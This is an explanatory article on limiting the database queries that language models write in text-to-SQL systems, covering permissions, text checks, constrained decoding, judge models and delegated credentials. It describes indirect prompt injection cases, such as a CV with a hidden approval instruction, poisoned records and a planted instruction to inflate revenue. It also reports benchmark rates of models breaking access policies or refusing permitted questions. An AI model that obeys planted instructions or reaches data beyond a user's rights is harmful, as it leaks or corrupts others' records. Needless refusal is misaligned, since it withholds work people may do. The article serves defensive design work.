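# Controlling AI-generated database queries at execution: permissions, sandboxing and approval compared with checking the query text

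## How a model's query comes to run, and where it can be stopped

Most organisations keep their records in databases, which have to be queried in a formal language, usually SQL (structured query language). Many of the people who need the records cannot write SQL. With a text-to-SQL system, a person asks a question in ordinary English, a language model writes the SQL, and a program runs it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) surveys more than a hundred papers and technical resources on the method, and Microsoft, Google, Databricks and Snowflake all offer it in commercial products.

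The command that the model writes, or generated query, can read or delete anything that the program's login can. Builders limit it in two broad ways. A text check examines the query before it runs, then allows, refuses or repairs it. An execution-time control limits what the query can do while it runs, regardless of its text. The database, the operating system, the network or the software that runs the model's tools can enforce such a limit.

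### Tables, roles and credentials

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A company might keep an `employees` table, with a row for each person and columns for an identifier and a department, and a `sales` table, with columns for the amount of each sale and the identifier of the employee who made it. The shared identifier lets the database match sales to employees. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between them, but does not include the data. In SQL, SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them.

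Before a program can run a query, it has to open a connection to the database. According to PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication*, the program names the database user it wants to connect as, and that name determines what it may access. The program supplies credentials, such as a password, to show that it may connect as that user. A role is a named set of permissions, and in PostgreSQL one role can represent a single user, a group or both.

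For most kinds of object, permissions start from almost nothing. Under the rules in PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner of a new table or an administrator can use it until someone grants access to another role. The grant can be narrow, since PostgreSQL can open particular columns for reading and leave the rest closed. (Row-level security, a related feature, filters the rows that each user sees.)

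### The sales analyst's question

Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, who measure how well models keep to such permissions, give an example that is simple enough to follow all the way through. A sales analyst has a role that covers the sales table but not sensitive employee details, such as identifiers and department assignments. The analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. With the table names spelled out, the model's query looks like this:

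```sql
SELECT employees.department, AVG(sales.amount)
FROM sales
JOIN employees ON sales.emp_id = employees.emp_id
GROUP BY employees.department;
```

The first line lists what to return. The next two match each sale to the employee who made it, and the last combines the matched rows into one row per department.

The query is valid SQL, but the analyst's role does not permit it. Fei and colleagues treat a permission as a triple of table, column and operation. A role may run a query *Q* only if the set of triples the query uses, Perm(*Q*), is contained in the set the role holds, Π (written Perm(*Q*) ⊆ Π). This query reads four columns. Two are in `sales`, which the analyst may read. The role does not cover the other two, `employees.emp_id` and `employees.department`, and either one alone would rule the query out.

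### From question to answer

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) traces the steps between a user's question and the answer in LangChain, a software library that connects models to databases and other tools. Newer products have added steps since the 2023 version it describes, but the basic order is the same.

LangChain first builds a prompt from a template with gaps for the user's question, the database schema and a maximum number of rows. The template sets out a sequence of question, query, result and answer for the model to continue. The model would otherwise complete the whole sequence and invent a result, so LangChain stops it at the result line, when the query exists only as text.

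LangChain then extracts the query from the text and sends it to the database over a connection the application has opened. The model has no login of its own. The database runs the query and returns rows, which LangChain pastes into the prompt before calling the model a second time. The model then completes the last line of the script by writing an answer from those rows.

Whether the sales analyst gets the department figures depends on the permissions of the application's database connection. If the connection uses the analyst's role, the database rejects the query (MySQL, for example, returns error 1142). If the application logs in through a shared account with wider permissions, the same query succeeds. In the test application that Pedro and colleagues built, the connection could reach every table and run any kind of statement, and the only restrictions were instructions in the prompt.

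Many current systems repeat this sequence. LangChain's documented SQL agent picks out the relevant tables, fetches their schemas, writes a query and checks it for common mistakes. If the database reports an error, the agent corrects the query and tries again until one succeeds. A refusal from the database may therefore not stop the agent, which can use the error message to write its next query. Data agents plan an analysis, issue a series of queries, run code on the results and write a report, so one request from the analyst might produce a dozen queries that nobody reads.

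Microsoft's documentation for its Fabric data agent, a commercial product, describes limits at several stages. The agent reads the schema with the requesting user's credentials, so it retrieves only the parts that the user is allowed to see. It generates a query, validates it and runs it over a read-only connection. The chat then shows at most 25 rows and 25 columns of the result.

### Mistakes, malicious users and planted instructions

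A model can write a harmful query without any attacker involved, by misreading the question, picking the wrong table or writing a command much broader than the task. Even the query above may be wrong. Fei and colleagues describe it as matching the analyst's intent, but it averages the amounts of individual sales, which equals revenue per employee only if the sales table holds a single total for each person. Suppose one department has two employees and ten sales of $100, and another has one employee and one sale of $300. Revenue per employee is $500 in the first and $300 in the second, yet the query ranks the second department first. Permissions don't prevent this kind of error, so an analyst with full access would get the wrong ranking without any warning.

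A malicious user tries to obtain something the system should withhold. This person often has a valid account. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says the biggest complication in shared systems is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

The third possibility, which is specific to language models, is prompt injection, or text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in data that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The recruiter's model is given the CV as data but may follow the instruction. David C attributes this to the lack of any boundary inside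 the model between data and instructions, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

Attackers can plant instructions in many parts of a database. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list table cells, schema comments and other metadata. In most of the attacks they study, an outside contributor supplies the data and an innocent employee later triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. Pedro and colleagues showed the same pattern in their chatbot, where a poisoned record led the model to generate a harmful query during another user's conversation. Our sales analyst could trigger such an attack without doing anything unusual.

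### The harms to limit

Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into three categories that still fit: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. A forbidden read is the plainest case of release, as when the analyst receives department assignments. Unwanted writes range from changing one telephone number to deleting a whole table.

Denial of use now often results from exhausted resources. A query can be valid, stay within its permissions and still tie up the database, because joining or scanning large tables can create enormous intermediate results. Wang and colleagues point out that the model can rarely predict this, because it knows little about table sizes or how the values are distributed. A few very common values in a column that two tables share can increase the work a query requires by orders of magnitude, and other users then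 wait or get no results.

Two further harms belong under release but need separate attention. The first occurs when a later step sends the retrieved rows to an external address, even if the read itself was permitted. The second occurs when several permitted queries together disclose restricted information. Fei and colleagues mention a role that may not read salaries but can estimate them by multiplying hourly wages by hours worked, both of which it may read. Their benchmark leaves out this kind of inference, and Wang and colleagues argue that conventional access control can miss it because each query is legitimate on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder had raised a similar doubt about systems that release statistics but withhold the individual records.

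Wang and colleagues also count misleading answers among an attacker's aims. In one of their examples, a planted file contains an instruction for the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5. Such an attack distorts the answer more than it expands what the query can reach, and limits on execution address it only indirectly.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two older ideas explain much of the advice about these systems. The first, least privilege, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit damage. A program that can read only two columns can do only limited harm if a bug or an attack makes it misbehave. LangChain gives the same advice for database connections, and adds that narrow permissions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

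A model receives its task in a sentence, so the permissions it needs are unknown until the request arrives, and they change with the next one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a phone app, whose developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent asked to comment on an issue in a software project needs write access to one comment box, but if asked to summarise the same issue, it needs no write access at all.

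The second idea is the confused deputy, a program that ends up using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) takes the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

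The user had no right to touch that file, and the compiler's code for writing output was correct. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. A text-to-SQL program that serves many people through one powerful account has much the same problem. When it runs the analyst's query, the database checks the query against the account's permissions, not the analyst's.

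Hardy thought the problem could be fixed by having the user give the compiler a token that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. The compiler then never has to apply its own authority to a file name that someone else supplied. David C is less hopeful about language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" because no comparable fix separates instructions from data inside a prompt. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the system can do when they do.

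### Six points of control

A system can apply such constraints at several points between the question and the answer. Query rewriting changes a query before it runs so that it can reach only permitted data or enforces a rule itself. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, often with quotas on time and memory. A gate holds an action until a rule or a person approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes an early form of gate called a "prescript", a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access.

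Applied to the sales analyst's request, the six points work as follows.

| Point of control | When it acts | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the model writes the query | The program leaves the `employees` table out of the schema that it gives the model. |
| Query text | After the model writes, before anything runs | A checker finds `employees.department` in the query and refuses it. |
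| Rewrite | After the model writes, before anything runs | Software replaces each table name with a filtered version that contains only what the analyst may see. |
| Database | When the query arrives and while it runs | The database compares the columns in the query with the role's permissions and returns an error. |
| Sandbox | While the query and any accompanying code run | The environment stops work that exceeds its quota and blocks connections to unapproved addresses. |
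| Gate | Before the query runs, or before its result leaves the system | The request waits until the person responsible for employee data approves it. |

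## What checking the query text can and cannot show

Text checks range from an instruction in the prompt to software that restricts which words the model can write. They all apply before the database does any work, so they need little computing and a refusal can include a reason. But they cover only the wording of a query, which alone doesn't determine what will happen when the query runs. Dave and colleagues recommend combining query validation with read-only execution.

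### Instructions in the prompt

The weakest check is to put the access policy in the prompt and tell the model to refuse any question that would break it. The same model then writes the query and decides whether the policy allows it, and text planted in the prompt can influence both. Wang and colleagues also warn that after a long session an agent may issue actions that its policies forbade at the start.

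Fei and colleagues measured how often such instructions fail when nobody is attacking the system. They started from three public benchmarks, which supply databases, questions and expert-written reference queries. Spider is the easiest. BIRD uses larger and messier databases from professional fields, while LiveSQLBench imitates company work and includes commands that change data. A language model proposed job roles and permissions for every database. Automatic checks and four annotators then screened the proposals, and those for 28 of the 53 databases passed at the first attempt. The finished benchmark has 21,502 instances, each pairing a question with a role.

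For each instance, a parser extracts the permissions that the reference query needs. If the role lacks any of them, the correct response is a refusal. The model receives the schema, the role's policy and the question, and it either refuses or writes a query. Fei and colleagues define three main measures:

- The violation rate is the share of all instances in which the model writes a query when it should have refused, or writes one that goes beyond the role's permissions.
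- The over-refusal rate is the share of all instances in which the model refuses a question that the role may ask.
- Safe-EX covers only the questions that the role may ask. It is the share of these for which the model returns a query that stays within the policy and produces the same result as the reference query.

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5 had a violation rate of 2.6% on Spider, 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench. Snowflake's Arctic-R1-7B, a smaller model specialised in SQL, reached 65.1% on BIRD. About 65% of the BIRD instances call for a refusal, so this model hardly ever refused. Across the models, violations became more common as the reference query joined more tables.

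The BIRD result for GPT-5 is easier to picture as 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Permitted query with the correct result | 210 |
| Permitted query with a wrong result | 140 |
| Correct refusal | 535 |
| Violation | 105 |
| Refusal of a permitted question | 7 |

The last two rows come directly from the published rates. The others are calculated from Safe-EX, which was 59.3%, and a combined score, AC-F1, which equals 2*T*/(2*T* + *V* + *O*). Here *T* is the number of permitted queries, *V* the number of violations and *O* the number of over-refusals. GPT-5's AC-F1 was 0.863, which gives a *T* of about 350. On these figures, GPT-5 should have refused about 640 of the 1,000 requests, but it wrote a query for roughly one in six of those 640. The violation rate is lower because it divides by all 1,000 requests, including the harmless ones.

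Of the 105 violations, database permissions would stop only the queries that touch something forbidden. In many violations, the model should refuse the question but instead answers a different one using only permitted columns, and the database runs the query. If the sales analyst asks about departments, for instance, the model might average `sales.amount` over the whole company. Fei and colleagues don't give the split for GPT-5, but about 65% of the BIRD violations by the smaller GPT-5-mini were of this type. If GPT-5 had the same share, the database would reject about 37 of the 105 queries and run the other 68. No forbidden column would leak, but the analyst might well be misled.

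Hiding the forbidden parts of the schema from the model has mixed effects. On BIRD, it lowered the violation rate of DeepSeek's coding model from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. With the columns it needed hidden, GPT-5-mini more often substituted permitted ones instead of refusing, and it guessed the names of real, forbidden columns about twice as often. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter SQL model on role-based examples from Spider cut its violation rate there from 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused a fifth of all requests. On BIRD, its Safe-EX fell from 38% to 17%.

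These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, under somewhat finer-grained policies. When the policy was enforced only through the prompt, the model broke it on 20.4% of questions adapted from Spider and 17.8% of those adapted from BIRD. A stronger model could lower these rates, but enforcement would still depend on a model that a planted instruction can influence.

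### Keyword lists and syntax trees

A check outside the model avoids that dependence. The simplest such check is a list of forbidden commands. The text-to-SQL agent in *AgentNLQ* (2026) is meant only to read data, so its guardrails block insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace statements.

A list like this can block the obvious ways of changing a database. It doesn't restrict which data a query reads, so the sales analyst's query would pass. If the software only searches for words, it will also reject harmless queries. REPLACE is an ordinary text function in many databases, and "update" might occur in a customer message that someone is searching for. The list also misses any harmful operation its author didn't think of, such as a SELECT that calls a function which writes to a table.

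A parser uses SQL's grammar to turn the query into a syntax tree, with the statement at the root and branches for its columns, tables, joins and filters. In the tree, an UPDATE command and the word "update" inside quotation marks are different kinds of node. The checker can then require a single SELECT statement that uses only approved tables and functions. Because this is an allowlist, the checker refuses anything the list's author did not anticipate.

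HeimdaLLM is an open-source validator that works this way. It can also check that a query contains a required filter, such as one limiting the results to the current customer's records. According to its documentation page, *Sql*, HeimdaLLM rejects a query if the model writes a column name without its table, because working out which table the column belongs to would require analyzing the schema. Developers ask the model to include table names, but it sometimes omits them.

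A filter can also be in the wrong place. A model may put the customer's identifier in the condition that joins two tables instead of in the WHERE clause. An inner join, which keeps only matching rows, returns the same result either way. An outer join also keeps rows without a match, so the misplaced filter does not remove other customers' records. HeimdaLLM's documentation therefore advises allowing only inner joins on equal values. This rule is sensible, but it also blocks legitimate outer joins, such as one that finds customers who have never ordered anything.

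HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* describes static analysis, which inspects code without running it, as "theoretically complete", meaning that it could in principle prevent every unsafe query. The page also acknowledges that SQL is complex, that every database has its quirks and that determined attackers may find flaws. The checker and the database usually have separate parsers. If they interpret a query differently, the checker may approve a query that does something else when the database runs it. Better testing can reduce that risk, but even a perfect parser can analyse only the query text, so static analysis can be complete only for rules about that text.

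### Comparing required permissions with the policy

The strongest version of this approach approves a query only if the role holds every permission the query uses, written Perm(*Q*) ⊆ Π. The checker has to collect columns from every part of the query, including joins, filters, grouping and sorting. It also has to match table aliases to the real tables and replace `*` with the full list of columns. Fei and colleagues labelled their reference queries this way using SQLGlot, an open-source parser.

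The sales analyst's query fails this test because of its two `employees` columns. The checker gives the same result every time, however persuasively someone words the request. For a simple query, the database makes much the same comparison, using its own parser and the permissions in force when the query arrives. The separate check is useful mainly because it runs earlier and can return a more detailed error.

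Both comparisons treat every use of a column alike. Suppose a company wants to let analysts see average salaries but not individual ones. `SELECT salary` and `SELECT AVG(salary)` need the same permission, so a rule about columns has to permit both or refuse both. Miyamoto and colleagues argue that a policy should depend on how the query uses each column, and their system, described below, has labels for these different uses.

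Checking queries one at a time also can't detect what several queries reveal together. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether rule-based syntactic analysis could classify interactions as safe or unsafe on two benchmarks that include such inference attacks. Even with the reference SQL, the analysis was right only 37% of the time on one benchmark and 60% on the other, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

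### A second model as judge

Some systems ask another model to read the query and the policy and then approve or refuse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with a single model that both applies the policy and writes the SQL. It scored refusals with F1, which is high only if a system makes most of the refusals it should and few that it shouldn't. When both models were GPT-4o-mini and the prompt had no worked examples, the separate check raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.88 on questions from Spider, and from 0.70 to 0.85 on questions from BIRD. But the checking model did worse with detailed policies, and its score on BIRD was 0.90 with short policies and 0.69 with long ones.

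Miyamoto and colleagues tried the same design with a 7-billion-parameter model as both writer and judge. Violations on the Spider questions fell from 30.7% to 13.0%, but the share of questions that received a safe, working query also fell, from 50.1% to 28.1%. They think a judge tends to miss the same violations as the writer when both are the same model.

More recent models can be much more accurate. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested judges on actions such as refunds, deployments and changes to records. In one part of their benchmark, only the evidence of permission changes, while the action stays the same. A refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A judge that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the cases wrong. Two of the eight judge configurations, including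 one based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, judged all 160 test cases correctly.

The other part uses 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate formally written permission rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. It wrongly refused ten permitted requests and approved one forbidden one, in which a user who owned a document asked to view the folder containing it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. Jing and colleagues also tested a second reviewer placed after Qwen3.5-27B, which caught the one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

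Counting blocked requests can also make a model's judgment look better than it is. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with findings and evidence, between 117 and 124 of the 160 responses contained no usable decision. The system blocked all of those actions, so a count of prevented harms would have included actions the model never decided to refuse.

OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers for the second part, so a builder whose policy is already in one of their formats can run the rules directly and doesn't need a model to judge those cases. A model is more useful when the rule or the evidence exists only in prose, such as an email that hands over responsibility for an account.

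### Preventing the model from writing a forbidden name

Constrained decoding restricts the query while the model is writing it. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it scores every possible next token. The software can set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which reduces their probability to zero.

*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) turns a role's permissions into a restricted version of the SQL grammar. If the role may only read, the grammar has no DELETE statement, so the model cannot write one. The restriction also applies to names. In one example, the database has a `salaries` table, but the role may use only `employees`, `employees_public` and `orders`. When the model is about to name a table, the software blocks the token `sal` because no permitted table starts with those letters.

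Column rules are harder to enforce this way. SQL puts columns before tables, so in `SELECT e.department FROM employees e` the model writes `e.department` before defining `e`. A context-free grammar describes how phrases nest but can't track what a name refers to, and Arjmandi concludes that no left-to-right filter based on such a grammar can enforce separate column rules for each table. GRID leaves column rules to a check on the finished query.

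Miyamoto and colleagues get round this limit by accepting a smaller part of SQL. Their system, PCC-SQL, identifies each column by its full table and column name, so the software knows which rule applies before the model reaches FROM. It refuses if the query later turns out not to include the table. Each column has one of four labels, which determine where the model may use it:

| Label | In the output | In a join condition | In a filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
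|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition-only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aggregate-only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No | No |

As the model writes, PCC-SQL tracks the current clause and whether an aggregate function is open. Wherever a column name can appear, it blocks every column whose label doesn't allow it there. If no permitted column remains, it discards the query and refuses. A question about salaries can therefore produce `AVG(salary)` even though the model can't write `SELECT salary`.

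Miyamoto and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee on any of the three benchmarks with any of the three open models they tested. The best model produced a safe, working query for 88.7% of the Spider questions. But safe queries were often wrong. On questions that the policy allowed, PCC-SQL with the largest model returned the correct result for 48.2% on Spider and 18.2% on BIRD. The BIRD result was still the best among the methods tried with that model.

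PCC-SQL needs access to the model's token scores, which rules out most commercial models offered over the internet. It doesn't support several common parts of SQL, including CASE expressions, window functions, unions and named subqueries that begin with WITH. A query can also comply with the policy's labels and still disclose sensitive information. For example, filtering on a condition-only medical column and listing the remaining names would reveal who has the medical condition.

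### The same text can have different effects

All these checks assume that the names in a query show what it will touch. Databases have several features that break this link.

When a query calls a function stored in the database, the query text alone doesn't show what the function will do. For example, `SELECT monthly_report()` names no table, but the function might read every salary or write to a log. In PostgreSQL, a function's owner can also make it run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

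Views, which are stored queries that people can use like tables, have a similar effect. An administrator could define `department_sales` from the `sales` and `employees` tables, and the analyst's query would then mention neither. The query would look the same whether the view publishes department averages while keeping employee records closed, as the company may want, or exposes every identifier by mistake.

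A trigger is code that runs automatically when someone changes a table. An UPDATE to one row of `sales` might run a trigger that recalculates a bonus, adds an audit record or sends a message to another system, and none of this appears in the command.

A more thorough checker could look up these definitions and follow them, but it would then rely on the state of the database as well as the text. That state can change between the check and the execution. For example, someone might redefine a view or withdraw the analyst's role. `SELECT *` returns whatever columns the table has when the query runs, so a column added after the query was approved can appear in its results.

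A query's effect also depends on the data. A command to delete all sales under $10 might remove most of a sweet shop's records but none of a wholesaler's. A join that finishes instantly on test data may occupy the real database for an hour. A query can also look ordinary and still retrieve an instruction that someone planted in the data for the AI to follow.

### What theory says about enforceable policies

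Computer science research on which policies each type of mechanism can enforce helps separate the practical weaknesses of text checks from the unavoidable ones.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at a definite point in a run and cannot be repaired later. Access rules such as "this connection never reads `employees.department`" are safety properties, and so is "the query finishes within 30 seconds". "The query eventually finishes" is not, because a query that is still running might finish later.

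An execution monitor can't enforce rules about information flow, because it observes only the run that takes place. Showing that an answer reveals nothing about a secret requires knowing whether the answer would have been the same if the secret had been different. Database permissions can therefore block reads of a column, but on their own they can't ensure that answers reveal nothing about it.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis and with rewriting a program before it runs. Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, meaning those for which an algorithm can correctly decide whether any given program complies. In a general programming language, this excludes most policies about behaviour, because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will ever reach a forbidden step.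 A monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it can stop the program at that step. Rewriting can enforce some policies that neither of the other methods can, since it can change what the program does.

A SELECT query without recursion or user-written functions contains no loops, and on a finite database it always finishes if given enough time and memory. A parser can always list the columns it names. The limits on analysing general programs therefore don't apply to checking those columns against the permissions. They matter when a query calls a procedure or function written in a general programming language, or when it uses recursion, which can keep producing new rows forever.

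But some questions about plain SELECT queries are hard as well. Suppose the policy describes the permitted data as the result of another query, such as all sales in the northern region. To approve a new query, the checker has to establish that everything it returns would also be in the permitted result. This must hold for every possible database *D*, because the data will change:

*Q*(*D*) ⊆ *P*(*D*) for every *D*

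Query containment is the problem of deciding whether a new query, *Q*, will always return a subset of the rows that a permitted query, *P*, returns. Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977 that it is NP-complete for conjunctive queries, which only select columns, join tables and filter on equal values. Their result ignores duplicate rows, which SQL normally keeps. Because the problem is NP-complete, every known method can become impractically slow as the queries grow, although short queries are usually manageable. With negation, as in a search for customers who have no orders, the general problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of queries, even though each query is an ordinary SELECT.

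A validator can avoid the problem by, for example, approving a query only if it contains the exact filter `region = 'north'` in the expected place, but it will then refuse some harmless queries. A database that removes the other regions' rows as it reads the table can enforce the same restriction without proving anything about the query.

### Where text checks help

A refusal from the database protects the data but may leave the user stuck. Fei and colleagues note that the application has then produced neither a permitted query nor a proper refusal, and someone may have to resolve the request by hand. An earlier check can tell the analyst immediately that they aren't allowed to access department assignments.

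Some disclosures also happen before the main query runs. If a user asks about a customer called Smith, the system might offer a list of matching customers, which may include people whose records the user shouldn't know about. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying the access policy before the system displays any matches. It also advises making these checks outside the language model, so that nothing the model writes can expand the set of permitted data.

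Specific error messages help the model too. In one comparison, Miyamoto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of the columns it had misused and up to three chances to rewrite the query. Its violation rate fell from 20.4% to 0.5% on the Spider questions and from 17.8% to 5.0% on BIRD, and its share of safe, working queries on Spider rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Arjmandi reports a similar benefit on Spider, where 94.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's queries ran successfully after one round of repair. Messages that the user can see should be less specific, because naming a forbidden column confirms that it exists.

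A text check can also lead the system to a permitted alternative, such as an average instead of individual salaries. Studies differ on whether this counts as a success. When the reference query needs forbidden data, Fei and colleagues treat any query the model writes as a violation. Miyamoto and colleagues treat a query that complies with the policy as a success, even if it answers a somewhat different question. Both views make sense in their setting. An average may be what a manager needs, but only if the system explains that it has replaced the figures the manager asked for.

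Permissions can't catch errors in the analysis, but a check of the query text can catch some of them. The validator in *GROUND* (2026), whose examples involve dealers' repair orders, compares each query with approved definitions of business measures. A repair order may cover several lines in a table, so counting lines would overstate the number of orders, and the validator requires queries to count distinct order numbers. When a query fails the check, the system sends the model a list of the problems and asks it to correct the query or give up, with at most three revisions. With an approved definition of revenue per employee, a similar check could catch the mistake in the sales analyst's query, which averages individual sales.

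*GROUND*'s validator also checks for signs that a query will use a lot of computing resources. It flags SQL that has no date filter when the question is about a particular period, and SQL that fetches every column from a large transaction table. Many databases can also estimate the resources a query will need without running it. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, for example, shows the planned steps and the number of rows expected at each one. Software can use these estimates to reject a query expected to scan a billion rows. But the estimates rely on stored statistics about the data, and can be badly wrong when the statistics are out of date or when values in different columns are related.

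## Choosing whose authority the query carries

A builder can run a generated query with the authority of a shared service account, the person asking, or a narrower credential issued for the agent's work. This choice largely determines how much harm a mistaken or injected query can do.

### A shared service account

A service account is a login that belongs to a program. The application uses it for every user, so the account needs permission to access any data that any of them might ask for. A mistaken query, or one caused by a planted instruction, can reach all of that data.

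The audit log is also less useful because all activity appears to come from one account, as Oracle (2026) points out in a technical brief on controlling agents' access to data. To find out who was behind a suspicious query, an investigator has to match it against the application's own records, if there are any.

Organisations accept these drawbacks because shared accounts need fewer connections and less administration. Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. Suppose an application has 500 users but rarely more than 20 run queries at once. With a shared account, 20 connections can serve everyone, and nobody has to create 500 database users. The password can stay the same for months, so long jobs don't fail halfway through. But a stolen password also works for months, and changing it affects every user at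 once.

A shared account is reasonable when it can access only data that all users may see, such as published statistics. Scheduled reports often need one too, because no user is present when they run.

### The user's own credentials

Connecting to the database with the user's own role keeps users from reaching data reserved for others. For example, a query that runs as the analyst can't read records that only the personnel manager may see.

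Running queries with the user's own permissions doesn't protect users from their own agents. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent to summarise staff feedback, and one of the comments contains a planted instruction. The manager has permission to read every salary and change job titles, so the injected query can do both. The attacker doesn't need a database account because the query runs under the manager's login, which makes this another example of the confused deputy problem. Most people also have many permissions unrelated to the question they are asking.

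The log now shows the manager's name, but not whether the manager or the agent issued the command. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, calls this arrangement impersonation. (An access token is a piece of data, usually signed and short-lived, that a program presents in place of a password.) A program that impersonates a user has the user's rights and is indistinguishable from the user, so the manager could be blamed for a deletion they never saw.

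If each connection belongs to one person, the application also has to keep up to 500 open or log in again for each request, which adds overhead. But removing someone's access is easier, because an administrator who withdraws the analyst's role in the database also stops the agent's queries.

### A narrower, delegated credential

With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts for the user with only some of the user's rights. In the method Jones and colleagues define, the application sends the user's token and the agent's token to an authorisation server and requests access to a service with specific permissions. The server checks both tokens, applies the organisation's policy and issues a new token. The new token's `sub` field identifies the user and its `act` field identifies the agent, so the log can record both. The user's original token can also list the programs that may act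 for that user.

If one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields nest to form a history of the agents involved. Services may consider only the user and the current agent when deciding access, so the entries for earlier agents can help an investigator but don't restrict access.

The standard defines the exchange and leaves the policy to each organisation, so a delegated token can still be too broad. For example, the requested permissions apply at every requested service. An agent that has to read the sales database and write to a report folder might request "read" and "write" for both in a single token, which would also let it write to the sales database. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

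A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it, but it may expire before a data agent finishes a report, and the application then has to obtain another. The standard's examples include one token that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour. Cancelling the original token may not immediately cancel a token issued from it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. If an administrator cancels the analyst's original token at 10:05, an hour-long token issued from it at 10:00 may work until 11:00, unless the builder has arranged for cancellations to carry over.

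Products also differ in how they record delegation. In the April draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across the common token types.

### Effective authority as an overlap

The narrowest useful rule is that a query may do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of permissions that each one allows, the effective authority *E* is their overlap:

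*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why the first two sets have to be separate. A user may ask for something the organisation running the agent prohibits, and the organisation may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use.

Suppose the sales analyst who asked about departments is also allowed to correct sales amounts and look up customers' telephone numbers. The agent serves several departments but has read-only access.

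| Permission | Analyst | Agent | Task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `sales.amount` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read `sales.emp_id` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read `employees.emp_id` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read `employees.department` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read `customers.phone` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change `sales.amount` | Yes | No | No | No |

The "Agent" column shows what a shared account would permit, including reading both forbidden `employees` columns. The "Analyst" column shows what the analyst's own credentials would permit. Those credentials block the original query but let an injected one collect telephone numbers or alter sales figures. Allowing only what the agent, the analyst and the task all permit prevents all of these. A manager with access to `employees` could get an answer to the same question, because the agent and the task already allow it.

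When one person has two roles, databases commonly combine the permissions of both. In Oracle's product, for example, someone who is both an employee and a manager gets everything that either role allows. A builder who adds the agent's role to the user's session in this way can easily make a mistake, because the query then gets every permission that either the user or the agent has, rather than only those they share.

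The task's permissions are the hardest to define. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary token permission such as `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or when the task ends. A builder can start by creating a role for each of a few fixed kinds of task, such as a read-only sales report. Some agent designs go further, using rules for each task that limit the arguments of every tool call.

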